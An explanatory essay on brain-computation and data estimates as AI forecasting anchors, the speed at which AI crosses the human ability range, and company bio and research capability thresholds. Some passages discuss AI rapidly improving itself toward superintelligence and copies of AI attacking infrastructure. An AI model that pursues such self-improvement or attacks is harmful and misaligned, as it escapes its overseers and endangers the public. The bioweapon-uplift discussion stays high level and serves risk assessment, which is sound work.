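Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's processing rate against chess. Deep Blue's specialized chips did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This comparison is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

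*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), published in the same journal, contains an exchange between Moravec and his critics. The computer scientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is an unusual, highly specialised tissue. He also preferred to compare neuron counts, which would make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina and lower Moravec's estimate. But his own calculation from signals in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, gave 10¹⁶ operations per second, 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because evolution can produce either one large neuron or two small ones with the same resources.

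The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether hardware was the obstacle. Moravec's examples of progress came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing power. Those researchers worked on problems they thought were hard because a program had to know so much. Moravec answered that AI's founders had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. The history of language models largely supports him, although they needed enormous amounts of text as well as faster computers.

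### Four ways to count

In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a much more thorough attempt, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He measured computation in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts the signals between neurons. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks this is probably enough to cover learning and the brain's other, mostly slower, kinds of signalling.

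Another method scales up from one part of the brain, as Moravec did. One of the remaining two starts from the energy the brain uses, and the other from how fast it moves information.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Moravec's figure for the retina, rescaled | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
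| Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit for ordinary computing on 20 watts | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The two retina estimates differ so much because the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it can anticipate motion and signal that something expected is missing. The networks that imitate it predict its signals better, but they may use far more operations than the task requires.

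Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 per cent. He compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not how few a better design would need.

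By 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ operations per second, so Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. Humanlike robots still did not exist, partly because creating a system takes far more computation than running it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

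### From operations to dates

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as Bio Anchors, used such figures to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI, the report treats computing power as the main bottleneck. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and how quickly the available computation was growing, then calculated when enough would be available.

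She estimated the training requirement mainly by multiplying three quantities: the operations per second of a model roughly comparable to the brain, the number of examples it has to learn from, and the length of each example. She called this length the horizon, and it is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. (METR's time horizon, by contrast, describes the tasks a finished model can complete.) For example, if a model runs at 10¹⁵ operations per second and needs 10¹³ examples, a number invented for illustration, training takes 10²⁸ operations when each example lasts a second and 3.6 × 10³¹ when each lasts an hour.

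Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she averaged over several. She also included other anchors, such as the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood and the total computation animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution. Cotra recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that the result was a probability of about 15 per cent by 2036 and a median date of about 2050.

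That median now looks much too late. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. The review draws on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra's model, and of a later version by Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective" computing power, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently programs use it, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, these rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold growth.

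Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which improved threefold each year when Cotra had expected about 30 per cent. She had relied mainly on one image-recognition paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, and she assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be even slower. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2019 matching the 2012 network was easy. When Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's version, its forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

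The computation used in training grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so at that rate the largest training runs of 2026 would take roughly 2 × 10²⁶.

The estimate of the brain's processing rate has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date. If Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ fed directly into the training requirement, moving from the bottom to the top would delay the forecast by seven years at the growth rate Cotra expected and by four at the rate that occurred. Dropping every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days also hardly changes the result, according to the review.

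Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, raised one of the main objections to the report. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such AI had appeared by the time of the review, and growth in computing power had predicted progress fairly well, which partly answers his objection. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive well before 2050 with or without a new method, and on that point he now looks closer to the truth than Cotra.

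### A four-year-old's eyes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for image recognition, compares data instead of operations. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate that the internet's text totals about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that AI cannot reach human-level intelligence by learning from text and should learn how the world works from richer data such as video.

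According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he assumes that the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the child receives 2 megabytes a second and 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 115 terabytes, in four years.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures the information in a person's output. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. The typist slows down sharply when forced to type random letters.

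The figure of about ten bits a second also applies to tasks that don't depend on finger speed. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. A record holder inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so ten is a rough typical value.

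At 10 bits a second, the same four-year-old has processed 576 million bits, or 72 megabytes. LeCun's total is 1.6 million times larger. The totals differ because the two calculations measure information flow at different places. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's internal activity, gives a figure for a point between them, the layer of the visual cortex where signals from the eyes arrive.

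| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total over 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 12,000 terabytes |
| Two optic nerves (LeCun) | 16 million | 115 terabytes |
| Arrival in the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 72 gigabytes |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 megabytes |

Estimates differ even for the information leaving the eye. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one optic nerve at up to 100 million bits a second, while *The restless brain* gives a figure of only a million bits a second leaving the retina. But most of the 1.6-million-fold difference between LeCun's figure and Zheng and Meister's comes from what they count. LeCun counts everything the eyes send to the brain, including the texture of the carpet, while Zheng and Meister count only differences in behaviour that matter to the task,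 which excludes how hard a typist hits a key.

The choice reverses the comparison with language models. If each character of English carries one bit, all the text on the internet contains about 10¹⁴ bits. A model that read all of it would have taken in about 170,000 times as much as the child has processed at 10 bits a second. Measured this way, the child needs remarkably little data. *AI Learning Efficiency* makes the same argument by counting words. A child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear only about 105 million words in four years, so the paper concludes that a system that needs vastly more does not learn as a general intelligence would.

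Zheng and Meister go further and expect machines to excel at every task people now do, because computing power keeps doubling. They call the debate over whether autonomous cars will match human drivers "quaint". People built the roads for drivers who process 10 bits a second, and engineers could rebuild them for much faster machines once the last human driver retires. But driving takes more than processing speed. The Waymo car that tried to get around highway patrol vehicles had misjudged the situation, and a higher processing rate alone would not have corrected that.

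### Repetitive pictures and blind children

The most common reply to LeCun is that visual data are highly redundant, because each moment looks much like the one before. High-definition video contains about 1.5 billion bits a second before compression. According to *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025), software can reduce this by a factor of nearly 190, to about 8 million bits a second, without most viewers noticing. English text shrinks by a factor of about eight if each eight-bit character carries one bit of information. Comparing raw bytes therefore overstates how rich the child's experience is. But the retina removes some of the redundancy before the signal reaches the optic nerve, so applying the full factor of 190 to the optic nerve would count part of the reduction twice.

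LeCun has answered that redundancy is useful, since a system learns by predicting one part of its data from another, and random data can't be predicted. A child can learn a lot from seeing many cups fall, but she learns much less from the thousandth than from the first, and the byte count is the same for both. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom IBM quotes, adds that people needed tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to the equations of electromagnetism. They had to form the right concepts, which more images would not have supplied.

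Blind children are a harder problem for LeCun's argument. A child blind from birth receives none of the 115 terabytes, yet typically learns to talk and reason. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who used even the word "look" sensibly. When told to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. Vision does matter for some skills: in the 1970s Selma Fraiberg and her colleagues found that blind babies sat up at about the usual age but crawled later.

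A blind child can develop general intelligence without the visual data in LeCun's comparison, but she explores the world through touch, sound and movement, so her development does not show that text would be enough for a machine. The comparison is a poor guide to what text can teach a model, since models that learned largely from text now complete programming tasks that take skilled people more than a day. It is more persuasive about everyday scenes, where models still misjudge which way someone is facing.

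### What the slow figure leaves out

Neuroscientists have mostly objected to the scope of the 10-bit figure. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Robots also have to balance, so a forecast about physical work has to include these signals.

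The figure has held up better for conscious tasks. Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's argument about these tasks "pretty airtight", and another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told Scientific American that they had apparently identified a basic limit on the brain.

It is less clear that 10 bits a second also limits learning. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information at that rate day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They considered whether the brain might store far more unconsciously, and responded by citing an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world in which the orientations of lines spanned about 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning this takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example shows that a visible change in the brain can involve very little information, but not how much a child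 stores when she learns to recognise hundreds of faces and find her way around a town. A test of memorising playing cards may not measure that kind of learning either.

The dispute also affects Elon Musk's proposal for living with advanced AI. He has said that brain implants from his company Neuralink should give people a connection fast enough to become "symbiotic with AI". Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits a second with an implant and could use a telephone instead. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister's rate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, so an interface can get faster and more reliable without giving a person more to say. Sauerbrei's objection doesn't answer this criticism of Musk's plan, because the signals that keep someone upright would add little to a conversation with an AI.

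### Whether physics protects people

Another argument is that the brain is already close to the limits of physics, so AI will not far exceed it. Jacob Cannell made a version of this argument in 2022 to dispute forecasts that an AI running on modest hardware could quickly make itself vastly more capable than people. Such arguments often rely on Landauer's principle, according to which erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of energy at body temperature.

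*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* makes an unusually strong version of the claim. It models the brain and estimates a physical minimum of 2.37 watts for the information the brain handles. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, which would make it 79 per cent efficient, whereas modern computers use about a billion times their minimum. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, attributes the model to Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo and calls their study pioneering.

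The figure of 79 per cent depends on what counts as information. At 2.37 watts, the brain would be erasing about 8 × 10²⁰ bits a second. Carlsmith's highest estimate is 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second, so the model implies nearly a million erased bits per signal. The total is this high because the model treats each new stretch of a neuron's voltage as erasing the information in the previous one. Most of that detail probably makes no difference to what a person thinks or does, so a computer could leave it out.

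Carlsmith, however, calculates that an ideal computer using the brain's 20 watts could perform up to 7 × 10²¹ simple operations a second, seven million times the 10¹⁵ that he thinks are probably enough to match the brain. Even this is not a strict limit, because a computer can in theory do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits.

Even if the brain turned out to be almost perfectly efficient, AI could still exceed its processing rate by using more power, because AI hardware doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, 35 times what a brain uses. A data centre that supplies 100 megawatts to such chips could run more than 100,000 of them, and a company can build more than one data centre.

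Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers do not share. Carlsmith lists the brain's limited volume and energy, the size of the genome, the slowness of cells and the inability to start again with a new design. A brain can be efficient at what it evolved to do and very bad at other things. Moravec estimated that a person doing general-purpose calculation carries out less than one instruction per second. He also noted that engineers can train one machine and copy the result to any number of others, whereas every person has to learn separately. Thousands of copies of a machine that programs well could transform a company or attack a power grid, even if none were more efficient than a human brain.

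The efficiency argument gives some reason to doubt that an AI could become vastly superhuman on a few chips just by rewriting its own code. If large gains require a lot of electricity and hardware, they will cost money, take time, and be easier for governments to notice. But better algorithms have been making computation about three times as useful each year, so today's hardware requirements are not a reliable guide to future ones.

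### What equal numbers establish

If a computer performs as many operations per second as a generous estimate for the brain, it probably doesn't lack the raw speed to do what people do. Its memory or software may still be inadequate. This comparison removes one reason for confidence that human-level AI is far away, but it isn't evidence of what any particular system can do.

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. The largest training runs of 2026, at roughly 2 × 10²⁶ operations, would use 200 times as many. Across Carlsmith's main range for the brain's processing rate, the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 20,000. Nobody could have predicted from these figures that the resulting models would be very good at programming but bad at counting blocks in a drawing.

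Equal amounts of data are even weaker evidence. A screen of random static carries more bits per second than any film, because nothing in it is predictable, but a child who watched it for four years would learn almost nothing. Neither LeCun's total nor Zheng and Meister's measures how much a system can learn, which depends on what the data are about and what the system already knows.

Cotra's method worked as well as it did because computation and ability had risen together in a long series of machines. Cotra used the brain only to guess how far that trend had to continue. Forecasters can learn more about what the next model will do from the last few models than from a more accurate count of synapses.

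## The range of human ability in arguments about AI risk

Forecasts based on the brain's processing rate estimate when machines will reach the human level. Many arguments about AI risk depend on how quickly machines then move through the range of human ability. If machines take decades to get from the ability of a weak student to that of a great scientist, people can study the weaker systems and correct their faults before the stronger ones arrive, but if machines take a few days, people won't have time.

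### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, makes the best-known case that AI would pass quickly through the range of human ability. Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence includes a mouse and a chimpanzee and continues far beyond Einstein. The village idiot and Einstein are close together on it, since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to one design. A chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. People usually picture the two at opposite ends of the scale because they deal only with other humans.

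The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted this picture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015) writes in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that Bostrom thinks the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. In a 2015 talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom said that AI progress would not stop at the human level. He imagined that machines would take many years of hard work to get from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's, and more to reach the village idiot's, but would pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

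The argument combines two claims, that abilities far above the human level are possible and that machines will cross the human range quickly. The first could be true and the second false, since machines might take a long time to cross the human range and still go far beyond it.

Bostrom supports the second claim with an equation: the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows equals the effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. He expects investment to rise as machines approach the human level. Beyond a point he calls the crossover, the machine would do most of the work of improving itself. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace (2014) summarises his conclusion that the step from human level to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, although he cannot rule out decades.

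Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the pace of AI progress, thought the case was weak. She used an invented example about Google to illustrate how far an ordinary project is from the crossover. If Google made searches 10 per cent faster and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time, which would hardly speed up the next improvement. She also questioned Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level machine could leap ahead by reading the internet, because developers would presumably have used the internet to get it to that level. She was right on this point, since GPT-2 had already learned from millions of web pages when it was still making basic errors, such as describing unicorns with four horns.

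### Similar brains, different results

Yudkowsky infers from the similarity of human brains that little engineering separates a weak mind from a brilliant one. *The range of human intelligence*, from Grace's research group AI Impacts, disputes this inference. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Each generation of people acquires new harmful mutations, so some people would think less well than others even if a better brain were extremely hard to build. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has no cognitive ability, though their brain often has much the same structure as a healthy one.

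The same page collects evidence that people differ widely in what they achieve. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. These results show that similar brains can produce very different results, as similar bodies do in running. The gaps don't measure differences in intelligence, though, because some of the variation comes from training or luck.

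Whether the human range is "small" also depends on how one measures distance. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) uses the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to person when measured by ratio (fivefold against threefold), but smaller when measured by subtraction (2 units against 5). Brain size is a crude proxy for intelligence, but any other measure would raise the same problem.

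Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, and attributed the disagreement to a "cultural gap", because he had grown up on science fiction about minds the size of planets. But neither man had a unit for measuring the distance. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly write that generality comes in degrees but that there is no mature theory of how to quantify it. Without such a theory, the diagram illustrates their view but isn't evidence for it.

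### What one person can do alone

Another reply is that an individual's intelligence explains only part of what people can do. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. They had ordinary human brains but lacked the local knowledge built up there over many generations, including how to prepare a common plant food safely. Grace (2022) includes this kind of reply in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, among her objections to the argument that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. In *New report*, Yudkowsky (2013) also takes seriously the question of how much of the gap between people and chimpanzees is due to smarter individuals and how much to accumulated knowledge.

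If culture and cooperation account for most of people's advantage over chimpanzees, a machine that matched one brilliant person would not gain humanity's power over the world. Einstein could not have defeated an army or built a power station by himself. Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, similarly can't see how one AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else. He thinks "intelligence" is just a name for having many good mental tools, and that there is no single place to improve it. So far the leading companies have stayed close together, with three reaching nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 within about two months of one another.

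The reply is reassuring about a single brilliant AI working in isolation, but much less so about many AI agents that can use human culture and cooperate with copies of themselves. Language models learn from an enormous part of what people have written down, and a company can run thousands of copies at once, so a comparison with a single person understates what the machines can do together.

### Decades in chess, years in ImageNet

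AI Impacts tested the claim that AI passes quickly through the range of human ability by measuring how long machines took to go from beginner level to surpassing the best people. For chess, it used Elo ratings, under which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. Beginners are rated about 800, and the highest human rating is 2,882.

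| Task | Passed beginners | Passed the best human score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| Naming objects (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

AI Impacts also found that machines took over 30 years to cross the range of human ability in draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the computer game StarCraft.

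AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the point when chess programs surpassed the best human players to 2006, nine years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning a match doesn't show that a program has the higher rating. The program Rybka reached a rating of 2,902 in 2006, and the best program was rated 3,558 by July 2020. Programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year afterwards. These rates are similar, so programs seem to have crossed the human range at an ordinary pace. The comparison is rough because the early ratings come from a chart without sources, and programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents.

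The Go results support both sides, because machines took decades to cross most of the human range but only months to cross the last part, where a warning matters most. Slate Star Codex recalls that in 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player and a later version beat that AlphaGo in 89 of 100 games.

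The three years listed for ImageNet is the shortest time in the table for AI to cross the human range, and also the least reliable figure. AI Impacts based the beginner level on five of its own staff and friends, whose median accuracy was 81 per cent, and the upper limit on a single trained annotator. If the crossing ended only when models matched the best person in the more careful 2020 baseline, it took eight years.

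Board games are also an odd sample of human abilities. Beginners play chess about as badly as anyone can, and the first complete chess program was already at their level. Slate Star Codex suggests an explanation through the analogy of a child who owns a powerful gaming computer but can only run Minecraft on it. If she needs a calculator, she has to build an extremely slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Moravec's account of reasoning implies that people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and they may differ mainly in how well they do this. If so, the gap between a chess novice and a champion is little evidence of how hard it is to improve a general intelligence. The explanation fits driving less well. Driving depends on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do, but self-driving cars still spent years between the level of the worst human drivers and that of the best.

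The time AI took to cross the range of human ability has been measured for only a few skills. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to measure it for more skills but found that developers often compare a program only with experts, so nobody knows when it passed beginners or average people.

### Forecasting and mathematics in 2026

Forecasting is a useful addition because it draws on general knowledge and judgement. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems estimate the probabilities of the same events. In the spring of 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points per question. By the spring of 2026 the gap was small. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points on questions from May to August and calls the result a statistical tie.

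Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A lead of 20 points means that the professionals gave the actual outcome roughly 22 per cent more probability than the machines did, for instance 61 per cent rather than 50. With a lead of 0.26 points, they would have given it 50.1 per cent rather than 50. The machines therefore closed nearly all of a substantial gap in little more than a year.

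The contest covered only the last part of the human range, because professional forecasters are far better than most people. It doesn't show when AI systems passed an average adult. It also compared a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professionals, so a typical AI system might do noticeably worse than the result implies. The AI team only drew level with the professionals. The next few contests will be informative, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom would expect AI systems to keep improving at a similar pace.

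AI systems did keep improving at mathematics. On the inventory of abilities by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 got less than half marks for mathematics, and GPT-5, released two years later, got full marks. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. In 2026, AI settled problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

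On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks, roughly, whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude's counterexample proves that the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the proof.

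In about three years, AI went from solving school mathematics problems unreliably to producing results that no specialist had achieved. These successes don't show how often AI solves open problems, because failed attempts are rarely publicized. Open problems also don't allow the usual comparison with a human baseline, since the best mathematician in the world and a ten-year-old both score zero on a problem that no one has solved.

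The time AI takes to cross the range of human ability has fallen from several decades to a few years, though the evidence comes from a small and uneven set of cases. One likely reason is that companies now spend far more on AI than hobbyists and university groups spent on chess. Another is that improving a general model raises its ability in many subjects at once, whereas better chess software did not improve Go programs. These shorter times are closer to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected, but three years is still much longer than "a few moments". It is enough time to test weaker systems, but little time to write a law or replace an examination system.

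The image of a single station has held up less well. Machines passed people at arithmetic by the 1950s, at chess in 2006 and at parts of research mathematics in 2026, but robots are still much worse than most adults at handling household objects. Slate Star Codex considers whether machines spend so long in the human range because they are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, but finds it odd that the average would fall within that range so often. A reader's comment gives a good answer, that people hold contests with machines only when both sides have a chance of winning.

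### Which human limits machines lack

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist and computer scientist Thomas Griffiths explains why machines need not slow down when they reach human level. He argues that human intelligence is a set of solutions to three limits: people have little time to learn, a fixed amount of computation, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

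People have to learn from few examples because anyone who needed thousands to recognise a tiger would not have survived. Even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience, and machines can have far more. GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which Griffiths calculates would take more than 5,000 years to say at 150 words a minute without a break. Engineers can therefore make up for machines' slow learning with more data, where enough data exists.

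People break problems into parts because their brains have a fixed capacity. The fastest human solvers of a Rubik's cube use about 50 moves, with intermediate goals such as completing one side, and a short booklet can explain their methods. Researchers have used powerful computers to show that 20 moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that listing them takes a gigantic table. Go experts similarly found some moves by AI systems alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for. A program that calculates far enough ahead can choose a move because it leads to a small advantage much later, without any intermediate goal.

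Because people can't copy their knowledge directly, they teach, write and divide up work. Griffiths sees language and scientific journals as ways around this limit, which connects his account to the argument about culture. Machines don't need these workarounds, because a company can copy a trained model, as Moravec noted.

Machines also have limits. Computation costs money, data on physical skills is scarce, and most models don't keep what they learn from one conversation to the next. Griffiths expected that systems free from human limits might lack traits such as setting intermediate goals, but today's language models routinely set such goals and write notes to themselves. One reason is that they learned from the writing of people who work that way. Another is that they can do only so much computation before producing each word, a limit somewhat like the human one.

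Griffiths traces the upper end of human ability to a short life, a small skull and slow speech, none of which necessarily limits machines. This account supports the claim that abilities beyond the human level are possible, but it doesn't show how quickly machines will reach them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks whom Brundage quotes, suggested in 2015 that AI might hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity that also limits people. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. The mathematical results of 2026 show that any such wall is beyond the level of the best human specialists in at least some fields. They don't show that it is equally distant in physics or politics, where progress also depends on experiments and on other people.

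### Thresholds defined by a novice or a researcher

AI companies publish frameworks that list which abilities would call for stronger safeguards, and they define many of those abilities by what people can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its "High" level for biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could do without the model, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline so that it doesn't rise as AI spreads.

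A model reaches the framework's "High" level for AI research if it would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the next level, "Critical", if it is a superhuman research agent or lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

Anthropic has one threshold for models that can help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that can help them make novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

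A novice is a sensible reference point for misuse. Very few people can make a biological weapon, and most of them don't want to. If a model gave that ability to anyone with a science degree, far more people could make one, and some of them would want to. The important measure is therefore how much the model raises a person's chance of success, which can't be found by comparing the model with an expert.

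In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models of mid-2025. The novices then attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent of those without), but this difference could be due to chance.

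The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because only nine people finished the core tasks. A trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of a novice's chance of finishing. It also does not show what the far more capable models of late 2026 would do.

Models of the same period did very well on written tests. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which asks about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. A model could thus outscore experts on questions about what goes wrong in an experiment and still not enable a beginner to carry one out. The beginner also needed manual skill and had to notice what was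 worth asking about.

This unevenness means that a test on novices can leave out the people a model helps most. Suppose a project needs both a good plan and skilled laboratory work, and a model raises anyone's chance of getting the plan right from 10 to 90 per cent but doesn't help with the laboratory work.

| Person | Chance of skilled laboratory work | Chance of success alone | Chance of success with the model |
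|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Trained technician | 80% | 8% | 72% |

The model multiplies both the novice's and the technician's chances of success by nine. A trial with 150 novices might well detect no effect, while the technician has gone from probable failure to probable success. There are fewer technicians than novices, but more technicians than experts who could do the whole project alone. A threshold for novices therefore needs accompanying tests on people with some of the necessary skills.

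Thresholds about replacing a researcher have a similar weakness. An AI system can be far better than any employee at proofs and programming and still choose poor research questions, as METR's tests of judgement suggest. Such a system couldn't replace a single researcher, but a team that supplied the missing judgement might work several times as fast with its help. OpenAI's criterion of progress in a fifth of the time avoids this problem because it measures the company's output rather than the model's resemblance to a person. However, the company can confirm the speed-up only after it has happened.

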